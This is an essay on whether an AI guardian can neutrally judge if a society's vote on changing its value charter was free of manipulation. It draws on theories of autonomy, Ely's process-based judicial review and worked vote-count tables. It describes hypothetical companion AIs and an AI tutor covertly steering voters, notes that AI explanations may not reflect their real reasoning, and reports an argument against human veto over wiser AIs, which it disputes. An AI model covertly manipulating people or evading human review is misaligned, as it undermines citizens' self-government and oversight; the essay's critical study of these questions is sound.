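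The order of arguments sometimes ought to affect a judge's verdict, so a judge isn't unreliable merely because it does. A student who hears a proof before the definitions may reject it because she misunderstood the terms, and a jury can weigh testimony better if it already knows that the witness is the defendant's brother. Argument 1 might explain what "free" means in the charter, which would make the 200 runs where the judge heard it first more trustworthy. But the other 400 would be more trustworthy if argument 1 is a vivid story about a voter's gratitude that colours everything the judge hears afterwards. The approval rates are the same in either case, so to choose the proper order, the guardian needs a further judgment about what argument 1 contributes.

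Finnveden and his co-authors let the AI systems decide which features of the process ought to be irrelevant, "as judged by themselves". The copies could even discuss which summaries to give to further copies. This might well help if some copies could show others that they had misread an argument. But the copies that heard argument 1 first may think it belongs there, and the others may not, so their disagreement about the right order could itself depend on the order in which they heard the arguments. *AGI and Lock-in* claims only that such a process could greatly reduce arbitrariness.

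A judge can also make errors that don't depend on the order of the arguments. If all 600 copies of the judge share a blind spot, an argument that exploits it will persuade them all wherever it comes in the sequence, and the test will show perfect stability.

If supervisors keep rejecting the more-informed judge, or copies keep disagreeing, an institution that feared drift enough could stop its systems from engaging with the question and choose a safe but suboptimal option. It could even build weak AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument and keep it from the other systems in future. This would protect a judge with a fixed goal from being tricked. But if the people overseeing a society's value revision did the same for voters, they would be suppressing an argument because it changed people's minds, and the first good argument against slavery probably changed minds too.

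### What equals would agree to

The guardian could compare the whole debate with an ideal one instead of examining each influence. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described an "ideal speech situation", in which anyone may take part and make or challenge any claim, and only the better argument persuades people. The political philosopher Joshua Cohen proposed in 1989 that a decision has democratic legitimacy if and only if free and equal people could all agree to it by reasoning together.

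Such a comparison helps when people have power over one another. The co-operative that offered winter food parcels only to households that pledged to vote yes would have no power over people who could feed themselves, so its success would be a sign that the debate was far from ideal. The guardian could conclude this without deciding whether the announcement was a threat or an offer.

But no actual debate meets the ideal. Joshua Cohen himself, in a passage that appears in *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), says that inequalities in power are "stipulated away" in both his model and Habermas's. Some voters will always have more money, time or confidence than others, and a model without such differences does little to help the guardian decide how much inequality is acceptable in an actual vote. If the guardian instead asks what the voters would have agreed to as equals, it is relying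 on hypothetical consent again.

The ideal also favours one side of some disputes about values. Leah, at thirty-one, believes that she ought to obey the elders. An ideal discussion requires that she be free to challenge anything they say, and she has decided to give up that freedom. Habermas and Joshua Cohen have good reasons for wanting everyone to have it. But a guardian that required such a discussion would be assuming that no authority should be exempt from criticism, which some religious voters deny.

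Dowding and Oprea ask for much less. They weaken Dowding's earlier conditions for persuasion in democratic deliberation, which required the speaker to share her own reasons and to seek the truth together with her listener. In their version, an influence is not manipulative if and only if it meets two conditions. The speaker must offer reasons that she finds suitable as grounds for the claim or choice, even if she has other reasons against it. She must also intend to give relevant and truthful information, without hiding information pertinent to her intentions. They consider it an advantage that neither condition relies on an account of rational autonomy.

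The reasons don't have to be good ones. Someone who urges a friend to get vaccinated because none of her own vaccinated friends has caught COVID-19 is using weak evidence, but she isn't manipulating him if she finds it convincing. A politician who cites a cold winter as evidence against global warming is manipulating the audience if he knows that this is a bad reason. Dowding and Oprea also discuss a letter in which the British tax office truthfully told late payers that nine out of ten taxpayers pay on time. The letter raised the payment rate by 4.5 per cent. In their view, whether it was manipulative depends on whether the officials responsible considered other people's punctuality a suitable reason to pay.

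Investigating the speaker is sensible because people are often wrong about what influenced them. Dowding and Oprea describe an experiment in California in which researchers hung one of five messages about saving energy on residents' doors. The message that most of their neighbours already saved energy had the largest effect on electricity use, but residents rated their neighbours' habits as the least important reason for saving energy. A guardian that relied on voters' explanations of their votes could make the same mistake on a much larger scale.

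Sincere people who spread falsehoods pass both conditions. Dowding and Oprea accept this, and add that whoever started the falsehood may have manipulated everyone along the chain. That seems the right way to assign blame, but the guardian also has to classify the consent of the voters at the end of the chain, who are misinformed whether or not anyone along it lied.

The conditions also depend on what is relevant. Dowding and Oprea suggest that a speaker ask herself what she would want to know before making the decision. A campaigner who cares mostly about loneliness would want to know how many people live alone, and might honestly not think to mention the effect on privacy. Her opponent would find that omission outrageous. Each can satisfy the conditions by her own standards, so a guardian that enforced the conditions would have to either accept both campaigns or apply its own standard of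 relevance.

Dowding and Oprea would decide when manipulation is acceptable by using the weight citizens themselves give to autonomy and welfare. They suppose the median voter in the United States weighs these differently from the median voter in Sweden, so a mildly manipulative nudge might be acceptable in one country and not in the other. For ordinary policy, this is an attractive way to avoid imposing a theory. But voters in the charter society are deciding how much independence matters, so a campaign that lowers the value they place on it also lowers the standard by which the guardian will judge the campaign. If the guardian instead uses the weights people had before the campaign, it favors the old values when judging whether people adopted the new ones legitimately.

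### Whose speech sounds like deliberation

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young objected that theorists who restrict discussion to critical argument "assume a cultural bias". *Norms of deliberation as culturally specific* explains her view that these norms often favour formal speech with a strict logical structure, so listeners may dismiss more everyday speech as lacking substance. Poverty and political domination keep people from speaking as equals, but some people have also absorbed the idea that they have less right to speak. *Deliberation as dispassionate and disembodied*, from Internet: Knowledge and Community, quotes her as saying that such norms also falsely identify objectivity with calm.

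Lynn Sanders made a related criticism in a 1997 article, *Against Deliberation*. She drew on studies of American juries, in which women, non-white jurors and poorer jurors spoke less often than well-off white men, rarely became foreman and were interrupted more often. Juries are a difficult case for defenders of ideal discussion because their members have equal votes, hear the same evidence and have to talk to one another. Sanders also observed that some citizens are better than others at making their arguments sound reasonable, and so already appear to be deliberating.

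A guardian could fix some of this by giving everyone equal time, but it would still have to recognise deliberation. An AI system that had learned to recognise good reasoning from court judgments and philosophy papers would probably rate a lawyer's speech above a sermon with the same content. It would then underrate the revival in influence C, and it might underrate any campaign by people who don't talk like lawyers.

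Young wanted democratic communication to include greeting, rhetoric and storytelling alongside argument. Wu (2022), in *論審議的多元溝通模式* (roughly, "On multiple modes of communication in deliberation"), agrees that deliberation should include more than argument, but would admit rhetoric and stories only if they meet minimum standards. They could then have different uses at different stages of public debate. This is probably the best reply available, since without any standards the demagogue's rhetoric would be admitted along with the preacher's.

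But somebody has to set the standards. Suppose a woman at a public hearing on the charter tearfully tells the true story of how her brother died alone in his flat and nobody noticed for three weeks. A critic says that one death is no basis for changing a whole society's values and that her story is meant to stop people thinking. She answers that anyone who can hear it and keep talking about median household size hasn't understood the question. The guardian can check the facts of her story, but that won't settle which of them is right about what the death shows.

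## Whether the classification must be a substantive judgment

Facts can't settle what the brother's death shows, but the guardian still has to decide whether a campaign built on such stories was free and informed. The argument that the guardian can't decide this without taking sides has four premises.

1. To enforce a rule of free and informed deliberation, a guardian must classify the influences on voters as acceptable or unacceptable.
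2. No criterion both decides the hard cases and is neutral between theories of autonomy and rational agency.
3. Those theories give different answers in cases that matter.
4. The answers affect which values can win a vote.

If these are all true, a guardian that enforces the procedure also partly determines the outcome. This could happen even if the guardian applied its standard perfectly.

### Barring only force and fraud

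A guardian might avoid most of this classifying by discarding only votes obtained through threats or deliberate lies, both of which courts have dealt with for centuries. The guardian wouldn't have to ask how much pity the film should arouse or what the singing did to people at the revival. It would object to only one of the six influences on the charter vote, the false statistic.

Force and fraud have hard cases of their own, such as the co-operative's offer of food parcels for pledges and the AI tutor's selection of true arguments. The tutor's selection can count as fraud only if fraud includes misleading omissions, and the guardian would then have to know which omitted facts were important.

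A more basic problem is that leaving the companion AIs alone has the same effect on the vote count as investigating and clearing them, because the people they influenced vote either way. A society that bars only force and fraud in practice accepts something close to Uma Narayan's minimal standard for healthy, uncoerced adults. This view is respectable, but Marina Oshana and Natalie Stoljar reject it.

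This reply saves the premise that a guardian must classify influences, but it makes the conclusion less alarming. If the charter disqualifies a vote only for force or fraud, the founders have made the substantive choice and the guardian mostly checks facts. The rule still isn't neutral, but the guardian has much less power over the result. The argument is most worrying when the guardian has to interpret a phrase as open as "free and informed deliberation".

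### Why a neutral criterion is hard to find

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) explains why some disputes over definitions might never end, though people may still come to agree on a definition of autonomy. Gallie imagined a championship in a game like skittles, in which the champions are whichever team plays best, regardless of the score. One team concentrates on the speed of its bowling, another on direction, and others on swerve or spin. There are no official judges, and play never stops. Each team's supporters call it the true champion and try to convert the others. They disagree about who the champions are because they disagree about what it means to play well.

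A concept is *essentially contested*, in Gallie's sense, if using it properly inevitably involves endless disputes about what its proper use is. It stands for a valued achievement with several parts, which people can reasonably rank in different orders. New circumstances can change what the achievement requires. Each side also knows that others dispute its use of the word. One of Gallie's examples is democracy, which some people take to mean mainly the majority's power to remove a government, while others take it to mean an equal chance for everyone to hold office or citizens' continuous participation in political life.

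Autonomy fits most of this description. It seems to involve endorsing one's desires, having acquired them in an acceptable way, and having some power over one's own life. Harry Frankfurt emphasises the first of these, John Christman the second, and Marina Oshana the third.

Autonomy may not meet one of Gallie's conditions for a contested concept. To distinguish such concepts from merely confused ones, he requires that the rival uses all derive from an *exemplar*, an original achievement whose authority every side accepts. For democracy, he points to a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. Autonomy has no obvious exemplar, so philosophers may be using one word for several things. If so, the founders of a charter could replace "autonomy" with several clearer words, but they would still have to decide which of those things a voter needs for her vote to count.

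A guardian would be like an official judge added to Gallie's championship. If the judge awarded the title for speed, the team that bowls for direction could truthfully complain that it had lost under a standard it never accepted, even if the judge timed every ball accurately.

The founders might answer that they asked the guardian to apply the word "free", not anyone's theory of freedom. In the 1970s, Ronald Dworkin described a father who tells his children to treat other people fairly. The father has some examples in mind, but he doesn't mean only those, and he might later admit that one of them was unfair. Dworkin said that such a father gives his children the *concept* of fairness, not his own *conception* of it, which is his particular view of what fairness requires. The children still need a conception before they can act on the instruction. A guardian told to protect free deliberation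 likewise needs a conception of freedom before it can decide what to do about the revival.

Sometimes the guardian can't decide whether an influence is manipulative without answering the question on the ballot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if someone plans to do something seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it may not be manipulative. Suppose a campaigner for the proposal makes people feel guilty about ignoring a lonely neighbour. Whether he has reminded them of a duty or manipulated them may depend on whether they owed that neighbour their company. The society is voting on how much weight duties of this kind should have, and the guardian has to rule on the campaigner before it can certify the result.

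These considerations make the second premise plausible but don't prove it, because a long-running dispute may still end. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that all philosophically ambitious institutions might eventually converge on very similar behaviour from very different starting points, perhaps because some form of moral realism is true. AI systems with centuries to think might find an account of autonomy that Frankfurt, Christman and Oshana would all have accepted in the end. A criterion based on that account would be neutral in the sense that nobody who had thought about it long enough would object.

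Convergence is a real possibility, and fifty years of disagreement among a fairly small number of philosophers is weak evidence against it. But the guardian has to certify this year's vote, and it can't yet show people whose theory it rejects that they would eventually agree with it. The guardian may also hinder convergence, because blocking the influences its present theory condemns could block the experience or argument that would have corrected the theory.

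People can agree on a verdict more easily than on a theory. Someone who thinks we discover our values by living with others may distrust any AI system that talks to each voter alone, and so object to both the tutor and the companions. Someone who objects to secrecy will also object to both. Where a guardian finds overlaps like this, it doesn't need to wait for philosophers to agree on a theory.

### Verdicts on the six influences

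The table compares four views of when a vote is free and informed. For each view, it gives the verdict that a guardian who held it would probably reach on a yes vote produced by one of the six influences. These verdicts are extrapolations, because none of the philosophers behind the views has discussed the charter vote, and defenders of the views might dispute some of the verdicts.

The minimal standard comes from Narayan. The endorsement view is Frankfurt's test of whether the voter wants the desire that moved her, and the history view is Christman's 1991 test of whether she resisted, or would have resisted, the way that desire developed. The independence view is a more demanding ideal. It requires people to reach their basic values without relying on a congregation, their friends or a companion that has shaped them since childhood.

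| Influence | Minimal standard | Endorsement | History | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Moving film | Count | Count | Count | Count |
| B. AI tutor | Count | Count | Discard, if she would have resisted on learning how it chose its arguments | Count, if she weighed the arguments herself |
| C. Religious revival | Count | Count, if she is wholehearted | Count | Discard |
| D. Neighbours | Count | Discard, if she wishes that fear of losing friends didn't move her | Count, if she saw the pressure and did not resist it | Discard |
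| E. Companion AIs | Count | Count | Discard, if she would have resisted on learning what they were doing | Discard |
| F. False statistic | Discard | Discard | Discard | Discard |

The false statistic fails in all four columns because the charter requires voters to be informed as well as free. Frankfurt's test alone wouldn't rule it out, since a person can wholeheartedly endorse a desire that rests on a lie. The agreement about the film is less solid than it looks, because a Kantian who shared Kant's distrust of oratory, if added as a fifth column, might discard the votes the film produced.

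A fair objection is that the table concentrates on hard cases. Nobody thinks a vote cast at gunpoint is free, and hardly anyone objects to a public debate where both sides are heard. We also use clear cases to test the theories. Many people doubt Frankfurt's theory because it would count even desires implanted by a hypnotist as the victim's own. They could hardly doubt it for that reason if they needed a theory to have any idea what autonomy was.

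A guardian could therefore do much of its work by ruling on clear cases, and many votes might involve no others. But if it reliably discards votes obtained by lies and threats, anyone with money to spend on changing the charter will spend it on companions, tutors and summer camps instead. Over time, more of the influence on voters will come from methods the theories disagree about.

### What the verdicts do to a vote

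Suppose that 1,000 people vote on the proposal, 700 in favour and 300 against. The film swayed 60 of the yes voters, the tutor 80, the revival 90, the neighbours 50, the companion AIs 100 and the false statistic 20. These groups do not overlap, and none of the six influences affected the remaining 300 yes voters. The guardian discards the votes that fail its standard and calculates the share in favour among the rest. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity every "if" condition in the table of verdicts is met.

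| Standard | Influences discarded | Yes votes left | Share in favour | Reaches two-thirds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | F | 680 of 980 | 69.4% | Yes |
| Endorsement | D, F | 630 of 930 | 67.7% | Yes |
| History, or a ban on hidden influence | B, E, F | 500 of 800 | 62.5% | No |
| Independence | C, D, E, F | 440 of 740 | 59.5% | No |

The same people cast the same votes in every row. With 300 votes against it, the proposal needs 600 in favour, so it fails if the guardian discards more than 100 of the 700 votes for it. It would still pass if the guardian discarded any one group, although without the companions' 100 votes it would have exactly two-thirds. There are 64 combinations of the six groups that a guardian could discard, counting the option of discarding none, and the proposal passes under only 10. Nobody would pick a combination at random, but small differences between standards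 can decide the result.

The guardian might reason that people swayed by an improper influence would otherwise have voted no, and count them as no votes. The proposal would then fail under the endorsement view too, with 63 per cent in favour.

This matters only when a vote is close. If 900 people had voted yes and 100 no, the guardian could discard all 400 votes that the six influences moved and still find 83 per cent in favour. But a guardian built to last will face some close votes. If each vote independently has a one-in-ten chance of being close enough for hard cases to decide it, the chance that hard cases decide at least one of twenty votes is about 88 per cent.

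The count is also lopsided. The guardian has asked what moved 400 of the people who voted yes, but not what moved any of the 300 who voted no. The charter has always ranked independence first, and some of those 300 presumably learned to value it from schoolbooks, films about people who made it on their own, or parents ashamed of a grown child living at home. If the guardian applied its ban on hidden influence to both sides and discarded only 50 of the no votes, the proposal would have 500 votes out of 750, exactly two-thirds. Under the independence view, discarding 80 no votes would save it.

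Examining both sides equally would reduce this bias towards existing values but wouldn't remove it, because a strict standard would still protect whatever values the society held when it appointed the guardian. If the guardian concluded that hardly anybody on either side had reached their values freely, it would have no valid vote to certify. The charter would then stay as it was, even though support for its current ranking was no more freely formed than support for the proposed one.

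Some protection for existing values is reasonable, because people need a stable charter to plan their lives around. The two-thirds threshold already provides this protection openly. If the guardian discards 260 yes votes, as the independence view requires, and leaves the no votes alone, a proposal needs 754 of the 1,000 votes cast to pass. This in effect raises the threshold from two-thirds to just over 75 per cent without a vote.

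Another problem with the independence view is that the proposal is itself about independence. People who think independence shouldn't outrank communal duty are more likely to decide together with their friends or congregation, because they think that is a good way to decide. Applying the independence view will therefore discard more of their votes than their opponents'. The guardian could defend this by noting that the charter still ranks independence first, and that judges ordinarily read one clause of a document in light of the others. That is a decent legal argument, but it means that the old ranking helps decide whether the society may replace it.

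### Ely's referee

American constitutional lawyers have had a similar argument since the 1970s. Some of the Constitution's guarantees are very vague, and unelected judges can use them to strike down laws passed by elected representatives. Ely (1978), in *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review*, proposed that judges should interpret these guarantees as protecting the political process instead of choosing which values are fundamental.

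Ely built on a footnote in a 1938 Supreme Court case about filled milk. The footnote suggested that courts might look more strictly at laws that restrict the political processes people normally use to get bad laws repealed, and at laws directed at minorities. Ely argued that courts should intervene when those in power block political change to stay there, or when a majority keeps benefiting itself at the expense of a minority whose support it doesn't need. He compared the judge to a referee, who steps in when one team gains an unfair advantage, not when the wrong team scores.

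An 1819 case shows how much such a judge can do without ranking values. Maryland had taxed the operations of banks it hadn't chartered, including the Bank of the United States. The Supreme Court struck the tax down, but said Maryland could still tax the Bank's land along with other land in the state. Either tax could in theory have ruined the Bank. As Ely explains, Maryland's other landowners would have resisted a ruinous land tax because they would have had to pay it too, whereas hardly anyone besides the Bank had to pay the tax on bank operations. The Court could see this difference without deciding how much tax is too much.

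Ely also gave a historical reason for keeping values out of a constitution. The framers seldom tried to protect a particular value from political change, and two of their most conspicuous attempts were to protect slavery and to prohibit alcohol. Removing the protection of slavery took a civil war, and prohibition lasted fourteen years.

Ely rightly called it a non sequitur to argue, as some writers had, that judges must choose values because their decisions always have consequences for values. A penalty may decide a match even though the referee doesn't care who wins, and an accurate ballot count also affects which values win. So a guardian's verdicts aren't substantive just because they affect which values can win. An argument that they are substantive also needs the claim that the reasons behind them depend on a contested view.

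Laurence Tribe argued that Ely's reasons did depend on contested views. In *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories* (1980), he maintained that judges can't protect the process without a theory of people's substantive rights. The protection of minorities is an example. Laws against burglary disadvantage burglars, who have little influence in any legislature, but nobody expects a court to protect them. To explain why a religious minority is different, a judge needs some view about which kinds of conduct a majority may forbid.

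Ely anticipated part of this. He accepted that one could call participation a value, and said that in that case judges should enforce "participational values", because they are the Constitution's main concern, they support representative democracy, and judges, as outsiders to politics, are well placed to protect them. He also admitted that judges would have to make plenty of "judgment calls". But he denied that enforcing fair participation is the same as declaring certain goods so important that no vote may touch them. That distinction survives Tribe's criticism, because a guardian that makes sure both sides can speak interferes less with a society's choice of values than one that forbids the society to rank independence any lower.

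Dorf (2004), in *Putting the Democracy in Democracy and Distrust*, thinks Ely's argument succeeds because Americans already believe in democracy, a premise Ely largely left unstated. Ely had pointed out that most of the Constitution is about offices and procedures. Dorf replies that this doesn't make democracy its most fundamental principle. He imagines a constitution that describes every office at length and then states, in its final provision, that its fundamental principle is respect for human dignity. Nobody would conclude that the offices are more fundamental because more of the text is about them.

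This need not be a weakness, since a procedure that people widely accept may not require a deeper proof. Dorf compares Ely with the philosopher John Rawls, who came to acknowledge that his principles of justice belonged to a particular kind of society with a particular history, but denied that this made them any less principles of justice.

A guardian could use the same defence for rules that nearly everyone in the charter society accepts, such as rules against lying about statistics or shouting down the other side. The defence wouldn't work for a demanding ideal of independence, since 700 of 1,000 voters have just declined to rank independence first. The guardian might reply that many of those 700 votes weren't free, but it would need the disputed ideal to show this. Ely's referee enforces rules that both teams accepted before the match, whereas the charter vote is partly about what the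 rules should be.

### When taking sides may be right

Even if the guardian has to take sides, it may take the right side. Suppose a charter allowed people to sell themselves into slavery by free agreement, and the guardian refused to recognise any such agreement as free. It would be taking sides against people who think some human beings are natural slaves, but few of us would want it to be more neutral.

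A judgment need not be arbitrary just because no general principle supports it. In Gallie's imagined championship, a wavering supporter of one team sees another team play superbly, realises how well it carries on what he has always admired about the game, and changes sides. Other supporters stay loyal but are a little shaken, which suggests that they recognise the force of the performance. Gallie concludes that even without a principle that ranks the teams, we can call some conversions more intellectually respectable than others and distinguish them from purely emotional or "wholly sinister" ones. He grants that people's allegiances also rest on differences of attitude that nobody can justify by logic.

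Citizens could judge a guardian in a similar way, by asking whether people who wanted the proposal to pass at least see the force of the guardian's reasons for discarding the votes that the companion AIs swayed. If most do, that is some evidence that the guardian is doing more than imposing its taste. Ronald Dworkin went further, holding that some conceptions of a concept are better than others and that a judge's job is to argue for the best one. On his view, a guardian that relies on a conception of freedom is doing what the founders asked it to do.

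These are good answers to the claim that a substantive judgment is a mere preference, but they don't show that the guardian is entitled to make such a judgment on the society's behalf. A doctor may be right that her patient needs an operation and still need the patient's consent. The founders asked for a procedural guardian because they wanted citizens to choose their own values, and the guardian would still be bound by that request even if its theory of autonomy were correct.

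Citizens would also need a way to know whether the guardian was right. They would have to check its theory of autonomy against their own theories, which it may already have decided are a product of manipulation. A mistaken guardian would repeat its mistake in every close vote, and it would discard the votes of some people who might have corrected it.

Gallie considered what happens when people realise that a concept they rely on is essentially contested. They might see rival uses as a permanent source of useful criticism, and argue better as a result. Or they might lose hope of converting everybody by argument, and decide "to cut the cackle" and get rid of their opponents. He thought this danger was no reason to hide the truth, since people who would react that way were never very patient with argument anyway. But most of the disputants he had in mind could only argue with one another. A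 guardian can discard the other side's votes, so it matters much more whether it regards people who hold rival theories as critics or as victims of manipulation.

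## Ways to limit the guardian's discretion

Even if the guardian has to rely on a contested view of autonomy, its founders can limit how many decisions depend on that view and how long it stays in force. Societies already limit judges by restricting what they may rule on, making them explain their rulings and letting other people overturn those rulings. Similar limits could make a guardian's mistakes easier to find and undo, though they wouldn't make the guardian neutral.

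### A short list of forbidden practices

Sunstein (2025) argues in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* that people have a moral right not to be manipulated. He is more cautious about a legal right, because a general ban on manipulation could easily be too vague and too broad. He would begin by banning the most egregious practices, which he regards as a form of theft. These include hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time.

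People with different moral theories can support such a ban. Sunstein (2022) explains in *Manipulation As Theft* that Kantians object to manipulation because it insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency. Welfarists, who care about how well people's lives go, object that it lets outsiders make choices for people who usually know more about their own situation. If a guardian enforced only bans that both groups accept, it wouldn't have to choose between their theories.

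The charter society could ban threats, deliberate lies about facts, ballots with "yes" already ticked, and official summaries that leave out a clause of the proposal. The comparison with theft applies fairly well here, since Sunstein counts votes among the things liars take from people without their consent. Campaigners would know in advance what they may not do, and the guardian would spend most of its time checking facts.

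However, much manipulation would remain legal. A reviewer in the socialist newspaper Morning Star agrees that the law should regulate practices like these but calls Sunstein's approach "extremely limited", because manipulation is also common in lobbying and propaganda. The European Union's AI Act may already have a gap of this kind. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that an AI system can mislead people without saying anything false, and that the Act's ban on manipulation probably doesn't cover such systems. The AI tutor in influence B is much like the systems the paper describes.

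Sunstein would leave most of the rest to public disapproval. In *Preventing Theft* (2025), the epilogue to his book, he says social norms should oppose manipulation, and the law should do so too in the most egregious cases. Newspapers and rival campaigns in the charter society could still expose the tutor, and voters could blame the people who built it. Public disapproval would work less well against the companion AIs, because many voters have trusted them since childhood.

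Somebody still has to decide which practices are bad enough to ban. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) points out that manipulation becomes a legal wrong only if someone proves a harm beyond a social wrong. A hidden fee costs a customer a definite sum, but it's much harder to say what harm the housing company's summer camps did to children who grew up to prefer shared life. The founders could let the guardian add a practice to the list of banned practices only if large majorities of both supporters and opponents of the current proposal condemn the practice. The guardian then couldn't extend the list by itself, but either side could protect a practice that was winning it votes.

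### Judges with different theories

Another option is a panel whose members apply different theories. Suppose it has one judge for each of the four views in the earlier count of 1,000 votes: the minimal standard, endorsement, history and independence. All four would discard the 20 votes that the false statistic swayed. They would split evenly on the neighbours' 50 votes and the companions' 100, and only one judge would discard the votes swayed by the tutor or the revival.

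If three of the four judges must agree to discard a vote, the panel discards only the 20 votes, and the proposal passes with 69.4 per cent. If two judges are enough, the panel also discards the neighbours' and the companions' votes, and the proposal fails with 530 votes in favour out of 830, or 63.9 per cent. The same thing happens if the founders leave out the judge who applies the minimal standard, because two of the remaining three judges are then a majority.

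A panel of judges prevents any single theory from determining every verdict, and a unanimous verdict deserves more confidence than one judge's. But the founders must choose which theories the panel includes and how many judges it takes to discard a vote. Those choices could easily determine the result of a close vote, even if the founders don't intend it.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) considers two similar arrangements for AI systems with much wider powers. If there are no moral facts, he would have an AI decide as if it were a parliament of moral theories, with seats in proportion to how many people would hold each theory after ideal reflection. To allocate seats this way on a panel on autonomy, someone would have to predict what people would believe after that reflection. The founders could instead allocate seats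 by what citizens believe now, but a vote on independence and duty is partly a vote on whether to keep those beliefs.

He also suggests that governments could require leading AI models from different companies to agree on a plan before handing over power, while human and AI investigators check for collusion. A guardian could also use judges from several companies. This would protect it against one company's agenda, but much less against mistakes the companies share, because they train their models on much of the same text.

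### Two kinds of mistake

Even a guardian with a good definition of manipulation will sometimes misapply it. Suppose it examines 10,000 influences, of which 500 are manipulative, and judges 90 per cent of each kind correctly. It will flag 450 manipulative influences and 950 legitimate ones. About 68 per cent of its flags will therefore be wrong, because legitimate influences outnumber manipulative ones by 19 to 1.

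A more cautious guardian might catch only 60 per cent of the manipulative influences but wrongly flag only 1 per cent of the legitimate ones. The table assumes that each guardian blocks whatever it flags.

| | Manipulative influences missed | Legitimate influences blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No guardian | 500 | 0 |
| Cautious guardian | 200 | 95 |
| Strict guardian | 50 | 950 |

To choose among these, the society has to say how bad the two mistakes are. Let *w* be the number of blocked legitimate influences that would be as bad as one missed manipulation. The total cost is then

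cost = *w* × (manipulative influences missed) + (legitimate influences blocked)

If *w* is below about 0.32, the society is better off with no guardian. The cautious guardian is best when *w* is between 0.32 and 5.7, and the strict one is best when *w* is above 5.7.

Nora Ammann, whose test asks whether people could steer a change in their own values, gives several reasons for taking blocked influences seriously. She argues that a society that systematically or arbitrarily keeps people from developing new values is authoritarian, even if it does so through social pressure. Such a society exposes people to arbitrary power and keeps them from shaping their own lives. Anyone who wants to be free to change their own values also has reason to protect that freedom for others. Following John Stuart Mill, she also thinks we should leave ourselves room to change our minds, because people have so often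 been wrong about morality.

Wrongful blocking is also hard to detect. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value collapse*, in which people who adopt an explicit measure of what they value stop noticing what it leaves out. For example, students who chase grades may lose interest in wisdom or curiosity. She adds that an AI system screening job applications would ignore promising applicants who didn't fit its criteria more consistently than a person would, so the firm would be less likely to discover that the criteria were too narrow. Similarly, citizens who never hear a blocked argument can't easily find out that it was a good one, whereas manipulation that the guardian misses sometimes leads people to complain later.

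These arguments support a lower *w* but don't determine its value. People who think the charter is already about right will lose little if the guardian blocks most attempts to change it, and might set *w* at 10. People who think their society is making a grave moral mistake might set it at 2, because they need others to hear unfamiliar arguments. The first group would choose the strict guardian and the second the cautious one, even if they agreed on every number in the table. Some would reject the formula, since blocking an early argument against slavery is far worse than blocking one more advertisement.

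The example also assumes that somebody knows which 500 influences are manipulative. In practice, the society would have to measure the guardian's error rates on a sample that somebody had classified, and people with different theories of manipulation would get different error rates for the same guardian.

### Published reasons and human appeal

If the guardian publishes its reasons, citizens can check whether it treats similar cases alike. Suppose it condemns one film for using music to intensify pity for an old man dying alone, but clears another with similar music about a daughter who gave up her career to nurse her father. Supporters of communal duty could point out the inconsistency without a theory of autonomy.

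Campaigners can also use published reasons to work out how to satisfy the guardian while changing as little as possible. And an AI system may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its verdict. Citizens can partly test for this by changing the feature that supposedly mattered, such as the music, and asking for a new ruling. But even if the explanation is accurate and the rulings are consistent, people can disagree about whether intensifying pity is objectionable.

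Appeals to human reviewers could correct some individual mistakes. Suppose reviewers look at all 1,400 influences that the strict guardian flagged and judge 80 per cent of each kind correctly. They release 760 of the 950 legitimate influences, but also 90 of the 450 manipulative ones. Blocked legitimate influences fall from 950 to 190, while manipulative ones that get through rise from 50 to 140. This is an improvement if *w* is below about 8.4, even though the reviewers are less accurate than the guardian.

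Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be a mistake to give humans a veto over AI systems that make better decisions than they do. He compares this to letting an amateur veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, which would not improve Carlsen's play. He adds that people have already made the moral changes they found easy to accept, so they will tend to dislike a wiser AI's most important advice. He also worries that human decision-makers will be too slow.

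Slowness matters much less here, since a vote on basic values can usually wait a few months. The chess comparison is stronger, but everyone agrees on what winning at chess is, and players can see from the results that Carlsen is better. Citizens have no comparable record of correct rulings on autonomy. The point about disagreeable advice is still a good reason to worry that reviewers may be quick to find manipulation behind views they dislike. The founders could reduce this risk by letting reviewers clear a campaign but not condemn one. They would be accepting more missed manipulation in exchange for fewer wrongly blocked campaigns.

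### A second vote instead of a veto

The guardian could also have the power to delay a change but not to prevent it. Britain's House of Lords has been able to delay most bills but not block them for good since 1911. A guardian that suspected manipulation would publish its findings, the society would vote again a year later, and the second result would stand. Citizens would then make the final decision about whether the companion AIs had misled them.

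A year's delay can do great harm to people who suffer under the old values. If the proposal were to abolish slavery, the guardian's caution would keep people enslaved for another year. Delay also does little about lasting influences such as the companion AIs, which would keep talking to voters during the delay.

The rules for repeating a vote can also favour one side. Suppose opinion is close enough to the threshold that a proposal has a 60 per cent chance of passing each time, independently of earlier votes. If it must pass twice, its chance falls to 36 per cent. If its supporters may try three times and need to win only once, its chance rises to about 94 per cent.

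The guardian would still have to judge when its suspicions justified a delay. A society could avoid the need for this judgment by requiring two votes for every change in its basic values. Sweden has a similar rule for its fundamental laws, which parliament can change only by passing the same text twice with a general election in between. The time between votes gives journalists and opponents a chance to expose a false statistic. But the rule slows every change, including those that nobody suspects were manipulated.

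### Letting citizens change the definition

The founders can't foresee every form of influence, and they may be wrong about autonomy. If citizens can change the guardian's definition of manipulation, they can correct both problems. But someone could manipulate the vote that changes the definition.

Suppose the charter bans hidden influence, and citizens vote on replacing the ban with the minimal standard, which would allow the companion AIs. For simplicity, assume the same 1,000 people vote the same way as before, moved by the same influences. The change would again get 62.5 per cent and fail under the ban, but it would get 69.4 per cent and pass under the minimal standard.

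Each definition therefore gives the result that favours it. The usual legal answer is to apply the existing rule until someone validly changes it, but this strongly favours the old definition. If that definition were broad enough to count most campaigning as manipulation, citizens might never be able to narrow it. The society could write a separate rule for votes about the definition, but citizens might later want to change that rule too, and someone would have to decide whether the vote to change it had been manipulated. Adding more rules only repeats the problem, so the society has to stop adding them at some point.

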